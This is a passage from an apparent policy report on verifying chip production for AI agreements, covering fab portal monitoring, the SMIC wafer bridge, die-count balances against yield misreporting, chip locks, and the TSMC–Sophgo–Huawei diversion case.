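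Each country could send 30 monitors to live near the other's plant. They worked outside the plant and never inspected the production lines. A fence with sensors, or cameras with motion detectors and lights, covered the perimeter. The plant had to announce any shipment large enough to hold a banned missile. At the portal, the monitors looked at the shipment, measured or weighed it, and X-rayed it if they needed to see inside.

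The rules also covered less obvious exits. They banned open underground passages, let monitors examine blocked ones, and required advance notice of helicopters and cranes except in emergencies. The monitors had their own power supply. Still, in March 1990, during a dispute over the X-ray scanner, the Soviets sent a few missiles out of Votkinsk unscanned.

Staff were the main running cost. Monitoring under the treaty lasted 13 years, so a full team of 30 would have amounted to 390 person-years at each plant. If a monitor cost $300,000 a year today, including housing and travel, a team that size would cost about $9 million a year per site, which is little compared with the several billion dollars it costs to build a fab.

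It is less clear whether the method would work for chips, which are much smaller than missiles. The small hidden plant would produce about 48,000 working dies a month. Before packing, these would take up about 25 litres and weigh less than 60 kg, so one person could move them in a few trips. A fab also has thousands of workers, and every day it receives chemicals and parts and ships out waste. Thirty monitors could not search everything and everyone without slowing the plant down.

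Baker proposes using portals at fabs to look for undeclared chips leaving and undeclared machines entering. Portals seem much better suited to detecting the machines. An EUV scanner weighs about 180 tonnes and arrives in dozens of crates, and an immersion scanner is also far too big to bring in unnoticed. A fence and a few monitored gates would make it difficult to add or remove one without telling the inspectors.

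For wafers, the monitors would do better to watch the cleanroom exits, where the operator already restricts what people carry in and out. A fab processing 20,000 wafers a month would send out about 27 standard 25-wafer carriers a day, few enough to check individually. Operators would worry about contamination and trade secrets, and someone would still have to watch the exits that staff use.

### The SMIC wafer bridge

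A monitor also has to decide where one plant ends and the next begins. This became a practical problem for BIS at SMIC's Shanghai complex, where Patel and colleagues reported in October 2024 that a bridge connects a restricted fab to a less restricted one.

A week later, McCaul (2024), the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, raised the bridge with BIS in *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement*. He complained that BIS could refuse to license a tool for the advanced line, SMIC South, and then approve the same tool for the building next door. His only source for the bridge was the report by Patel and colleagues, so the letter isn't independent evidence that it exists.

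| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A bridge joins the two buildings | Patel and colleagues published an image of it |
| An automated track inside can carry wafers | Patel and colleagues state this, but an image from above can't show it |
| The advanced line uses tools in the other building | Patel and colleagues infer this from the bridge |
| SMIC has broken US export law | McCaul infers this mainly from SMIC's 7 nm chips |

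The bridge makes sharing easy, but it doesn't prove that sharing happened. Chipmakers often connect neighbouring buildings to run them as one fab. McCaul calls SMIC's progress at 7 nm a "smoking gun", but the chips only show that SMIC had the tools it needed, not how it got them. His letter also suggests that BIS approved enough licences for SMIC to build up a stockpile, in which case SMIC would have had less need for the bridge.

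The claim became stronger as others repeated it. After BIS issued new rules in December 2024, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, wrote that SMIC "could easily use" the bridge to transfer American technology (Shilov, *US lawmakers fire back at government's chip sanctions against China*). ThePrint then reported that SMIC had done so. No one seems to have published evidence of a transfer.

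SMIC doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the claim about the bridge. In 2020, four years before the report about the bridge, the company said it made chips only for civilian and commercial customers and had no relationship with the Chinese military, according to Fox Business' *U.S. tightens exports to China's chipmaker SMIC, citing risk of military use*.

If the buildings do share tools, the track would carry wafers from the advanced line to a machine next door and back, so no machine would have to move. Inspectors who checked each building separately would find every tool in its licensed location. They would need the track's records of which wafers went where, or they could treat the two buildings as one plant.

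The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the second approach in its December 2024 rules. It still counts each building as a separate facility, but a connection between two buildings that allows production across both is now a warning sign. The exporter must treat both buildings as advanced fabs unless it can show that the one receiving the tool is not making advanced chips. The exporter is also supposed to ask BIS for an opinion. This is a good rule for a monitor that can't get inside the buildings, because it puts the burden of proof on the exporter.

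The rule makes the lawmakers' criticism that BIS had failed to address wafer bridges look overstated. But it covers only physical connections, and a truck can carry wafers or tools between neighbouring buildings that have no bridge. BIS also tightened its policy towards SMIC more directly. In 2020, the U.S. Department of Commerce applied a presumption of denial only to items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm or below. This left out many tools that could also make older chips. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* notes that the December 2024 update extended the presumption of denial to multiple SMIC entities.

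According to Shilov, the remaining case-by-case policy for SMIC Shanghai applied only to equipment for 200 mm wafers. Some of those tools also work with 300 mm wafers, but the tools most critical for advanced chips have no 200 mm version. This limit made the bridge less useful for getting new American tools but did not affect tools already in the building.

McGuire (2025) argued in congressional testimony that rules aimed at particular companies can't keep pace, and called for limits covering all of China. This is probably right for an export-control monitor that can't inspect fabs. A narrower rule could be enough for inspectors with access, as long as they could visit every building the wafers might reach.

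### An older plant running a newer process

A company could hide advanced production without a second building by making 7 nm chips at a plant that reports making only older ones. The name it gives its process would not help inspectors much. Patel and colleagues describe how CXMT, the Chinese memory maker, renamed its 17 nm or 18.5 nm process as 19 nm, and how a change in how US rules measured the process then put it outside the controls.

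In December 2024, BIS stopped using that measurement for ordinary computer memory. Its new test is whether a memory cell is smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or the chip stores more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. A laboratory with a sample can measure both, whatever the company calls the process.

Inspectors could do something similar with processors by measuring the pitch, the distance from one line in a repeating pattern to the next. The finest pitch that a scanner can print in a single exposure is:

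minimum pitch = 2 × 0.25 × wavelength ÷ NA

NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the lens can collect. An immersion scanner uses 193 nm light and has an NA of 1.35, which gives a minimum pitch of about 71 nm, though the limit is closer to 80 nm in practice. The tightest pitch in a typical 28 nm process is about 90 nm, so one exposure is enough. The smallest features of a 7 nm chip have a pitch of about 30 nm.

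To make fine features without EUV, the fab prints a set of lines and coats their sides with a thin film. It then removes the original lines, which leaves two thin walls of film where each line stood. Repeating the process gives four walls per original line. Each round needs extra deposition and etching, and the fab must align the layers very accurately. An inspector who followed a batch through the plant would see these extra steps, but the individual machines are harder to interpret.

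| What inspectors find | Why it is suspicious | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An EUV scanner | Older chips don't need one | Research, if the operator declared it |
| More immersion scanners than the declared output needs | Advanced wafers need many more exposures | Planned expansion, or machines under repair |
| Many tools that deposit films one atomic layer at a time | They make the thin walls of film | Memory chips and some 28 nm steps |
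| More etchers than expected | Advanced wafers need more etching | Tests of new machines |
| Repeated rounds of film and etching on the same layer | The fab is printing finer lines than one exposure allows | Memory production, or a declared 14 nm process |
| A pitch well below 70 nm on a processor wafer | The process is more advanced than 28 nm | None, if the plant declared only 28 nm |

Extra machines are an especially weak sign in China. Patel and colleagues report that fabs there often put a Chinese tool beside a foreign one and run the same experiments on both, so that engineers can improve the Chinese version. A plant doing this would have more machines than its output requires.

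Measuring a wafer is the clearest check, but only if inspectors choose the wafer. An operator that picked the sample could hand over a real 28 nm wafer every time, so inspectors should be able to stop a batch without warning at a step of their choice.

### With and without access

| Question | From outside | From supplier records | On site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the plant expanded? | Satellites can show new buildings | New machine orders | Inspectors can measure the rooms |
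| Which machines are there? | Very little once the roof is on | What suppliers delivered, and to whom | What is there now |
| How much do they run? | Only rough signs from power and traffic | Service visits and some laser counts | Sensors and records for each machine |
| Do two buildings share production? | A bridge may be visible | Engineers may notice during a visit | Records of wafer movements |
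| Is there a hidden room? | Sometimes, during construction | Deliveries with no declared use | Pipes, ducts and tracks that lead to it |
| Which process is the plant running? | No reliable sign | Hints from masks, photoresist and tools | Measurements of a wafer |

Scher and Thiergart rate physical inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs as highly feasible and estimate that setting them up would take less than a year. These measures include cameras, inventory audits and employee interviews. However, they have low confidence in most of their estimates, which assume political will comparable to that behind the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. A year seems plausible for cameras and tool lists, but instruments that protect the operator's secrets could take longer.

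There are few enough fabs to inspect regularly. Baker notes that TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC each report fewer than 20 modern fabs, while the IAEA carried out 2,900 field inspections in each of 2019 and 2020. Monthly visits to 80 fabs would come to only 960 a year, though a thorough visit would need specialists who are already in short supply.

An export-control monitor has no such access to Chinese plants. McCaul wanted BIS to demand checks at every SMIC plant and to pause all of the company's existing licences if Beijing refused. This could work while SMIC needs American tools and parts, but the threat will weaken as SMIC replaces them with Chinese ones.

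## Counting wafers and dies at a known fab

Inspectors can work out how many chips a fab could make from a list of its machines. To find out how many it did make, they have to count wafers and dies and check that none went missing on the way to the customer. Koopmanschap and Barten find some form of production tracking in six of the eight proposals for AI agreements they reviewed, though only three include inspections of fabs. Any such count is weakest at the test at the end of the line, because dies that fail the test are normally dropped from the records.

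### One month's balance

Suppose a fab finishes 10,000 wafers a month, and each holds 63 dies the size of an H100's. Inspectors would expect three sums to work out:

wafers in process at the start + wafers started = wafers finished + wafers scrapped + wafers in process at the end

dies tested = wafers finished × 63 = dies passed + dies failed

good dies in stock at the start + dies passed = dies shipped + good dies in stock at the end

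The first sum includes wafers in process because each wafer takes about three months to make. A wafer finished in June was usually started in March.

| | True figure | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers in process at the start | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Wafers started | 10,200 | 10,200 |
| Wafers scrapped | 200 | 200 |
| Wafers finished | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wafers in process at the end | 30,000 | 30,000 |
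| Dies tested | 630,000 | 630,000 |
| Dies passed | 504,000 (80%) | 485,100 (77%) |
| Dies failed | 126,000 | 144,900 |
| Good dies in stock at the start | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Dies shipped | 500,000 | 481,100 |
| Good dies in stock at the end | 44,000 | 44,000 |

Both columns balance. The fab has shipped 18,900 working dies in secret, and an inspector who only checked the arithmetic would find nothing wrong.

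Large fabs keep most of these numbers in a manufacturing execution system, the software that holds their batch records. A laser marks a number near the edge of each wafer. After the last step, the test equipment produces a wafer map, a grid that shows which dies passed.

| Number | Where the fab records it | Who could falsify it | What inspectors could compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers started | Manufacturing execution system | Production planners | Wafer suppliers' invoices |
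| Wafers scrapped | Scrap log | Process engineers | The scrapped wafers and their laser marks |
| Wafers finished | Transfer records from the line to the test floor | Production managers | The test floor's own count |
| Dies tested | Log on the test equipment | Test engineers | Finished wafers times 63 |
| Dies passed and failed | Wafer maps | Test engineers | A second test of some of the dies |
| Dies shipped | Packing lists and invoices | Shipping staff | The packaging plant's receipts |
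| Dies in stock | Warehouse records | Warehouse managers | A physical count |

An employee stealing dies could probably change only one or two of these numbers and might leave a mismatch. A cheating state could have the fab's managers change them all to match, so agreement among the fab's own records is weak evidence. Inspectors learn more from another company's records or from objects they can count themselves.

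### False yield

The fab could hide the 18,900 dies by reporting a yield of 77 percent when the true yield is 80 percent. Even if a quarter of them failed in packaging, the rest would make about 14,200 H100s a month. The small hidden plant described earlier makes 10,800 H100-equivalents a month and needs a building, machines and a supply of wafers. Misreporting the yield requires none of these, though someone would still have to find memory and packaging for the dies.

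Most checks on the fab's activity would miss the lie. Purchases of wafers and photoresist, electricity use and the scanners' exposure counts would all match the declaration, because the fab did process 10,000 wafers. Of the measures Baker lists against under-reported output, only monitoring what leaves the site could catch it. A month's hidden dies would take up about 12 litres and weigh 28 kg.

The simplest way to fake the yield is to edit the wafer maps. A more careful operator could tighten the test instead, for example by requiring each die to run slightly faster than the customer needs. Good dies would then fail, and the test log would accurately record the failures. Repeating the test would give the same result, so inspectors would have to agree on the pass mark in advance.

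Chip designers have worried for years that a foundry could make extra copies of their chips and sell them. In *Hardware Metering*, a University of Florida lecture, Tehranipoor (2018) points out that a designer who relies on the foundry's tests can't verify the yield. But designers often buy whole wafers, and a designer who tests every die would know how many work. A treaty inspectorate couldn't count on the designer to report a discrepancy if the designer and the fab were both helping the same government cheat.

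Inspectors could try to work out what the yield should be. In the simplest model, defects fall at random and the share of dies without one is:

yield = e^(−A × D)

If yield is e^(−AD), where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit area, a yield of 80 percent on a die of 8.14 cm² implies 0.027 defects per cm², and 77 percent implies 0.032. If the same line also made phone processors of 1 cm², their yield would be 97.3 percent at the lower defect density and 96.8 percent at the higher. To tell which was true, inspectors would have to rely on a difference of half a percentage point, and the two designs may not be equally sensitive to defects. The comparison could expose a large misstatement of yield, but it would probably miss a misstatement of three points.

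### Counting the failed dies

A better approach is to require the fab to show inspectors the dies it says have failed. MIRI suggests something like this in a follow-up to its draft treaty. Inspectors would use cameras and spot checks, count components at several stages of production, and make sure defective parts are properly disposed of.

In the example, the fab reports 144,900 failed dies but has only 126,000. A die this size weighs about 1.5 grams at full thickness, so the container should hold 213 kg of silicon. It would be 28 kg short, which an ordinary warehouse scale could detect.

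The operator would therefore have to replace the missing dies with, for example, blank pieces of silicon. About 13 percent of the dies in the container would then be fakes. If inspectors examined 22 randomly chosen dies under a microscope, they would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one fake. Real failed dies from an earlier month would be better substitutes, so inspectors should destroy or seal each month's dies as soon as they have counted them.

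To count dies, inspectors would often need access to the packaging plant as well as the fab. *CSST* (Rahman, Forte and colleagues, 2014) describes how a foundry usually sends whole wafers to a packaging plant, which cuts them up. The failed dies therefore leave the fab with the good ones, and inspectors who watched only the fab would lose track of the failed dies.

Dies are convenient to count after sawing. The wafer sits on sticky tape in a frame, and after the cut a machine picks off the good dies and leaves the failed ones in place. A photograph of the frame would then show which of the 63 positions were empty, and software could compare it with the wafer map. Checking 10,000 wafers a month this way would take about 330 photographs a day.

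Baker describes two ways to deal with chips that nobody will use again. Inspectors can watch their destruction, with unattended cameras as a backup, or the owner can store the chips until they are obsolete. Storage would take up little space, since four years of failed dies from this fab would amount to less than 5 cubic metres of solid silicon, but someone would have to guard them throughout. A machine can crush the chips in minutes because silicon is brittle, so destruction seems the better default, perhaps after a few weeks' delay in case inspectors want to retest something.

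MIRI is optimistic that inspectors could locate "effectively all newly produced chips" once monitoring is in place. It guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape the system altogether, mainly because states hid chips beforehand or pooled chips not designed for AI. One fab that under-reported its yield by three percentage points could add another 500,000 in about three years, so MIRI's optimism is justified only if control of failed dies works from the start.

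### Test wafers and partly working dies

A fab also processes many wafers that aren't for sale. Engineers use them to measure film thickness, look for stray particles or fill empty slots in a furnace. They often strip, polish and reuse test wafers. The number of wafers a fab buys therefore won't match the number of product wafers, even if the fab diverts nothing.

The operator could record some product wafers as test wafers. At 80 percent yield, 375 such wafers would contain 18,900 good dies. Most test wafers go through only a few steps, so exposure counts from the scanners could reveal a "test wafer" that received every layer of a processor. Engineering wafers are harder to judge because engineers run them through the whole process to try out a change, and many of the dies work. Any wafer that receives all its layers should go into the balance, whatever its purpose.

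Scrapped wafers need the same treatment. In the example, the fab reported 200 wafers as scrapped. If it secretly finished them, it would gain about 10,000 good dies. Inspectors could require the fab to keep scrapped wafers, or their pieces, until someone has read the laser marks.

Partly working dies are a more serious problem because they can be useful even when every record is true. The H100's die has 144 identical processing units, and Nvidia sells its main version with 132 switched on. A die with only 100 working units would fail that standard but could still do roughly three-quarters of the work. If 5 percent of the dies in the example were like this, the fab would truthfully report 31,500 failed dies a month. Together, those dies would have the computing power of about 23,900 H100s, which is more than the fab hides with the false yield.

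Chips can also be diverted after the wafers leave the fab. *A Novel PUF Based SST to Prevent Distribution of Rejected ICs* warns that faulty and partly working chips can enter the supply chain from untrusted packaging and test plants. The paper is about unreliable parts in critical equipment, but a government that wanted hidden computing power might use these chips.

The best solution is probably to stop asking which dies are good. Inspectors would treat every printed die as a possible AI chip until it went to a declared customer or they saw it destroyed:

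dies printed = dies shipped + dies added to stock + dies destroyed

In this balance, stock includes failed dies awaiting destruction. The operator would gain nothing by editing a wafer map or tightening a test, because it would still have to account for every die recorded as failed. Inspectors and engineers would also not need to argue about how many working units a die needs to count as a chip. The balance assumes that inspectors know how many dies are on each wafer, which they can check from the photomasks or a finished wafer.

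### Why counting is better than estimating

Nuclear inspectors keep a similar balance, but much of their material is liquid or powder, which they must measure rather than count. They add the material that arrived during a period to the starting stock, then subtract what left and what remains at the end. The result, called "material unaccounted for", is rarely zero because every measurement has some error.

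Suppose the error has a standard deviation of σ. To limit false alarms to 5 percent of honest periods, inspectors should raise the alarm only when more than 1.65σ appears to be missing. They will then catch a real loss 95 percent of the time if it is another 1.65σ above that threshold. The smallest loss they can reliably detect is therefore about 3.3σ.

This can be a lot of material at a big plant. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the error on the annual balance is 1 percent, σ is 80 kg and the smallest reliably detectable loss is about 264 kg, or 33 times the IAEA's significant quantity. Monthly balances with the same percentage error could detect a sudden loss of 22 kg, but a gradual loss could still add up to much more.

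An inspectorate that estimated a fab's yield would have the same problem. Suppose the true yield varies from month to month with a standard deviation of one percentage point, or 6,300 dies. Inspectors could then reliably detect only losses of about 20,800 dies or more, slightly above the 18,900 in the example. Even that assumes they know the normal yield. If the operator had lied from the first month, their estimate of the normal yield would be based on false reports.

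Counting every die would greatly reduce the error. If breakages and clerical mistakes left a standard deviation of 100 dies a month, inspectors could reliably detect a loss of 330. Nobody has published this standard deviation for a real fab, but it would have to be 57 times as large as in this example before inspectors could no longer reliably detect the loss of the 18,900 dies.

Dies are also harder to control than plutonium, which emits radiation that a detector at the door can pick up. The same detector would miss a die in someone's pocket. Baker notes that enriching uranium in centrifuges scatters distinctive particles, and sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Inspectors could learn from a good count that dies were missing, but the count wouldn't help them find out where the dies had gone.

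Baker finds no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to do so but never carried out their plans. The accounting may have deterred other states, but none has seriously tested it.

### How many dies to check

Inspectors can automate the counting but can't examine every die closely. They would have to take random samples, as they would with a large fab's machines. If 1 percent of items are false, the probability that 300 independent checks find at least one is:

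1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The size of a large batch hardly affects this result. If 1 percent of the 481,100 dies that the fab reports shipping were false, that would be about 4,800 dies, and 300 checks would be enough. If only 0.1 percent were false, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks for the same probability.

The calculation assumes that the inspectors choose the dies at random and that the operator can't predict or influence the choice. It also assumes that a check always recognises a false item. If a check recognised one only 80 percent of the time, the probability of detection would fall from 95 to 91 percent, which is tolerable.

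The chance of detection would fall much more if the sampled dies were not independent. Suppose all the false dies were in 1 percent of the carriers, and inspectors saved time by taking 25 dies from each of 12 carriers. They would still check 300 dies, but would have only an 11 percent chance of opening a carrier with false ones. Inspectors should spread the sample over as many carriers as possible.

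They also have to sample from the list of failed dies, because that is where the 18,900 hidden dies in the example are falsely recorded. 300 checks of the declared shipments would find none of them.

The operator should also have to submit each wafer map before knowing whether inspectors will select that wafer. The IAEA uses "mailbox declarations" for a similar purpose. Baker suggests that sites could also have to hold chips for a minimum period before shipping them. Without a holding period, an operator could always claim that a missing item had already shipped.

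Honest fabs make mistakes, so a false record isn't proof of cheating. If one record in a thousand were wrong by accident, inspectors who checked 300 records would find at least one error about 26 percent of the time. They would need a rule for when to take a larger sample, and they should agree on it before they find the first discrepancy.

### Numbering and locking the dies

Many processors carry an electronic chip ID, a number that the manufacturer writes into the die's permanent memory. In the scheme that Rahman and colleagues describe, the ID includes the die's position on its wafer. If customs officers seized a chip whose ID gave the position of a die that the fab had reported as failed and destroyed, that one chip would prove the report false, even years later.

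The operator would try to prevent this by changing the number. The memory that holds it is usually designed so that nobody can freely rewrite it later, but the fab can still write a false number in the first place. Tehranipoor notes that a foundry can also leave the number off or put the same one on several chips. Someone would notice a duplicate only after reading the number on both chips, and one of them would probably be in a secret data centre.

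A physically unclonable function, a small circuit that turns random variations between chips into a fingerprint, is harder to copy. It can do this, for instance, by comparing the speeds of supposedly identical oscillators. The manufacturer can't choose the fingerprint or give it to another chip. The fab can still make extra chips and never register them, and the missing registration helps only if inspectors obtain one of those chips. In 2018 Tehranipoor considered these circuits not yet reliable, because age, temperature and electrical noise can change the result.

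Designers have also proposed chips that don't work until they receive a key. In one scheme, called EPIC, the foundry sends the designer a number from each chip and gets back the key that unlocks that chip. Tehranipoor explains that a foundry can defeat this by underreporting its yield. The foundry has to unlock a chip before it can test it properly, so it can falsely claim that many chips failed and ask for more keys.

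Rahman and colleagues try to solve the problem by hiding the test results from the foundry:

1. Each die generates a random number, which locks its functions and scrambles its test results. The die encrypts the number so that only the designer can read it.
2. The foundry tests all the dies and sends the designer their IDs, encrypted numbers and scrambled results.
3. The designer works out what each die would have produced if it worked, and tells the foundry which dies passed.
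4. The packaging plant cuts up the wafers, packages the good dies and tests them again. The designer first supplies a new random number, so that the plant can't simply send back old results.
5. The designer sends a separate key for each chip that passed both tests, and can limit how many keys it issues.

The lock consists of extra logic gates on some of the chip's signal paths. Each gate also takes two control inputs, and it passes the signal unchanged if they match and inverts it if they differ. Without the key, many of these signals come out inverted and the chip doesn't work properly.

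A treaty inspectorate could perhaps issue the keys instead of the designer. Dies stolen before packaging would then be useless unless the thief could break the lock. This would improve on counting because inspectors wouldn't have to notice the theft.

However, the scheme was designed for an honest chip designer working with a dishonest foundry. A government that controlled both could leave the lock out of some masks or build in a way around it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* explains that when the hardware designer is untrusted, a verifier has to confirm that the chip matches its stated design and that the design has no backdoor. The verifier would have to do this at least for the chip's security module. The inspectorate would also need to know that nobody else had the keys. Another weakness, according to *A Novel PUF Based SST to Prevent Distribution of Rejected ICs*, is that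 the scheme covers tests of a chip's internal circuits but not functional tests of whether the chip does its job.

Chip locks therefore suit inspectors who distrust a foundry but trust the company whose chips the foundry makes. If a state has its own designers and fabs, monitoring failed dies is a cruder method but depends less on hardware that the state itself has made.

### Keeping the yield secret

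All of these checks could reveal the yield, which chipmakers guard closely. The cost of a good die is the cost of the wafer divided by the number of good dies on it, so a competitor who knew the yield could estimate the fab's costs, and a customer could use it to bargain. SMIC also has a political reason for secrecy, because Washington would learn from an accurate yield figure how well its export controls were working.

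*Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes this as a trade-off between transparency and security. States need information to check that others are complying, but the same information can help a rival. The article says US and Soviet inspection teams routinely included people there to gather intelligence, and that both governments quietly accepted it. China would have good reason to expect inspection teams at a fab to include such people too.

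The article argues that a monitoring tool is easier to accept if the inspected state can confirm that it collects only the agreed information. Researchers studying nuclear warheads have worked on "information barriers", which process a sensitive measurement and release only a limited result. A fab could similarly use a sealed computer that receives the numbers of dies printed, shipped, stored and destroyed, and shows only whether they balance.

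Both sides would have to trust that computer. *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a data centre that both have inspected, where they could run calculations on private data. The data centre is meant for checking AI workloads, but calculating a fab's balance takes far less computing and could be done there too.

The fab could also use cryptography to prove that its numbers add up. It would publish a "commitment" to each number x:

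C(x) = gˣ × hʳ

Here g and h are public values in a suitable mathematical group, and r is a random number that the fab keeps secret. Nobody can work out x from C(x), and the fab can't change x later. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their numbers. Inspectors could therefore combine the commitments for dies shipped, stored and destroyed and compare the result with the commitment for dies printed. To show that the totals match, the fab would need to reveal only the combined random number.

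The proof would hide the yield but would not show whether the numbers were true. Someone would still have to weigh the failed dies and photograph the frames, and that person would learn the yield. This is a good argument for using a neutral third party, whose staff could see the figures, sign the totals and report only discrepancies to the governments.

Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, recommend neutral verification authorities and privacy-preserving data sharing. They focus mainly on whether hardware is trustworthy, for example whether anyone has tampered with a design, rather than on how many chips a fab has made. After surveying existing countermeasures, they conclude that none gives enough protection on its own. They would reserve the strictest checks for the most critical chips, which would presumably include AI processors.

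Industry groups have worked out how to link permanent device IDs with outside certificate authorities and factory data, but implementation has been "spotty, at best", according to Semiconductor Engineering's *New Rules Put The Squeeze On Semiconductor Gray Market*, which attributes this to the lack of a compelling economic reason to invest. A treaty would give companies a different reason, but it would have to overcome the industry's caution about sharing data. A manager at the test-equipment maker Teradyne calls the industry "extremely risk-averse" in Semiconductor Engineering's *Zero-Trust Data Sharing Architectures Redefining Chip Manufacturing*.

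The U.S. Air Force's *MQA Report* quotes Congress on "quantifiable assurance", a Pentagon strategy to protect the integrity and confidentiality of chip designs. The strategy relies on data that commercial chipmakers already collect at each step of design and production. This suggests that a government can get useful evidence from a fab's own records, though these companies want the Pentagon as a partner.

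| Remedy | How far anyone has tested it |
|---|---|
| Counting and destroying failed dies under watch | MIRI proposes it; no public trial by inspectors |
| Electronic chip IDs | In commercial use, but a dishonest fab can copy or omit them |
| Physically unclonable functions | In use on some security chips; they identify a chip but don't reveal extra ones |
| Hidden test results and unlocking keys | A research design from 2014; no known use on AI chips |
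| Neutral third party | The IAEA does this for nuclear material; only proposals for fabs |
| Information barriers and cryptographic proofs | Research on nuclear warheads; no known use for counting dies |

Industry groups and researchers have also suggested registries to track each chip from the factory onward. *Silicon Provenance*, from the chip industry's trade association SEMI, recommends a digital record from raw wafer to finished device, with cryptographic signatures and independent audits. *ICtoken* (2024) proposes a registry in which the designer enrols each chip after fabrication and every later sale adds an entry. Extra chips would have no entry and would stay locked. But a registry that starts with good chips would miss a die that the fab had reported as failed, so it should record each die after printing and before testing.

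A cooperative foundry could test the basic count without waiting for a treaty. For a few months, its managers could remove a known number of dies, replace them with blanks and adjust the records, while a team that didn't know the number tried to find the loss. The trial would show how large the ordinary counting error is, which matters more than any other unknown in the balance. It would also show how much of the foundry's yield data the team needed.

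## Orders placed under false names at contract chipmakers

A foundry that accounts for every wafer and die can still supply a forbidden customer if the buyer lies about who the chips are for. Counting dies would not have caught the largest known case, in which TSMC made AI processors that ended up with Huawei.

### How TSMC came to make Huawei's dies

Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020, when the United States extended its controls to chips that foreign fabs make for Huawei with American technology. According to CSIS, TSMC was due to make a 7 nm AI chip for Huawei that year.

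By 2023, TSMC was making large 7 nm dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining machines. Sophgo sold its own AI processors, so the order was plausible. In October 2024, TechInsights, a Canadian firm that analyses chips, took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. Reuters' sources said it matched a die Sophgo had ordered. TSMC notified the US government and stopped shipping to Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei, directly or indirectly.

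BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025, in a batch of 14 companies in China and two in Singapore. The official reasons, quoted in JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*, include "a risk of diversion to Huawei". Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee, calls Sophgo Huawei's "front company" in a letter quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, and says the shipments took place in 2023 and 2024.

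| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List | Documented | US government notice |
| An Ascend 910B contained a TSMC die | Reported, with little dispute | TechInsights' teardown; a Taiwanese official told the New York Times that the chips reached Huawei |
| Sophgo ordered the die | Reported | Reuters' sources; Moolenaar's letter |
| Sophgo knowingly acted for Huawei | Alleged | Moolenaar's letter; Sophgo denies it |
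| Huawei received 2 million to 2.9 million dies | Estimated | Government officials who spoke to CSIS; Patel and colleagues |
| TSMC knew who the real customer was | No public evidence | |

Both estimates are minimums. With the packaging losses and the lower performance figure used earlier for the 910C, two million dies gave Huawei about 450,000 H100-equivalents, and the higher estimate implies about 650,000. The small hidden plant described earlier would need between three and a half and five years to produce that much computing power.

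Sophgo's order was small for TSMC. If 80 dies fit on a wafer and 60 percent worked, Sophgo needed 42,000 to 60,000 wafers. That is about 0.2 percent of what TSMC ships in two years, too little to stand out in the company's totals.

### The legal outcome so far

The US Commerce Department opened an investigation into TSMC. Reuters reported in April 2025 that the penalty could be $1 billion or more, according to the Dutch Tweakers article *Reuters: TSMC krijgt mogelijk miljard dollar boete*. No penalty or settlement appears to have been made public by late November 2026.

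The reported $1 billion fits the die estimates fairly well. The maximum fine is twice the value of the transactions, so $1 billion implies orders worth at least $500 million, or $170 to $250 per die. At 48 working dies per wafer, this comes to $8,000 to $12,000 a wafer, and industry estimates put TSMC's 7 nm price at around $10,000. However, the $1 billion figure may have been based on the same die counts.

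The case may still be open despite the silence since then, because export-control cases can take years to settle. In February 2026 the toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for sending equipment to SMIC through South Korea without licences. This was the legal maximum, according to Novruz (2026), *US Department of Commerce fines 'Applied Materials' $252 million*. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* dates the last of the company's 56 violations to July 2022, more than three and a half years before the settlement. TSMC's last shipments to Sophgo were more recent, in autumn 2024.

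Applied Materials also misread the law and knew that its customer was SMIC, whereas TSMC seems to have been deceived. Being deceived would probably reduce TSMC's penalty but not necessarily remove it, because a company can owe a civil fine under US export law without knowing about the violation. An analyst told Reuters that TSMC might be liable because the risk of the technology reaching a company like Huawei was too high.

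### What a teardown can and can't show

To find out who made a die, an analyst dissolves or grinds away the package and photographs the bare silicon under a microscope. The die's edges often carry letters and alignment marks that help identify the design. The analyst then cuts a thin slice with an ion beam and measures the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring under an electron microscope.

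Each foundry's process has its own combination of dimensions, shapes and materials, so the analyst can compare the slice with chips of known origin. This works even for similar processes. When TechInsights first found an example of SMIC's 7 nm process in 2022, it thought the process looked like a close copy of TSMC's, but it could still tell the two apart.

Laboratories rarely publish their prices, but as a rough guess, exposing and photographing a die costs a few thousand dollars, and a full study of its manufacturing process costs tens of thousands. A government can easily afford this, but getting a chip is harder. Ascend chips mostly go to Chinese customers inside complete servers, so someone has to buy or borrow one in China and get it to a laboratory.

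A teardown doesn't show who ordered the die, but the foundry can find out, if it cooperates, by comparing the photograph with its customers' design files. One teardown is also weak evidence of quantity, since Huawei could use TSMC dies in some 910Bs and SMIC dies in others.

A larger sample could help to settle the dispute, described earlier, over how many Ascend dies SMIC has really made. If analysts took apart 20 randomly chosen Ascends and found TSMC dies in all of them, they could be 95 percent confident that SMIC had supplied fewer than 14 percent:

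1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

The main weakness of teardowns is delay, because the forbidden chips have to be in use before anyone can take one apart. According to CSIS, SMIC began producing 7 nm chips in July 2021, about a year before TechInsights found one. In the Sophgo case the delay was 10 to 21 months, depending on when in 2023 the shipments began. If TSMC delivered the dies evenly over 18 months, each month of delay gave Huawei another 25,000 to 36,000 H100-equivalents.

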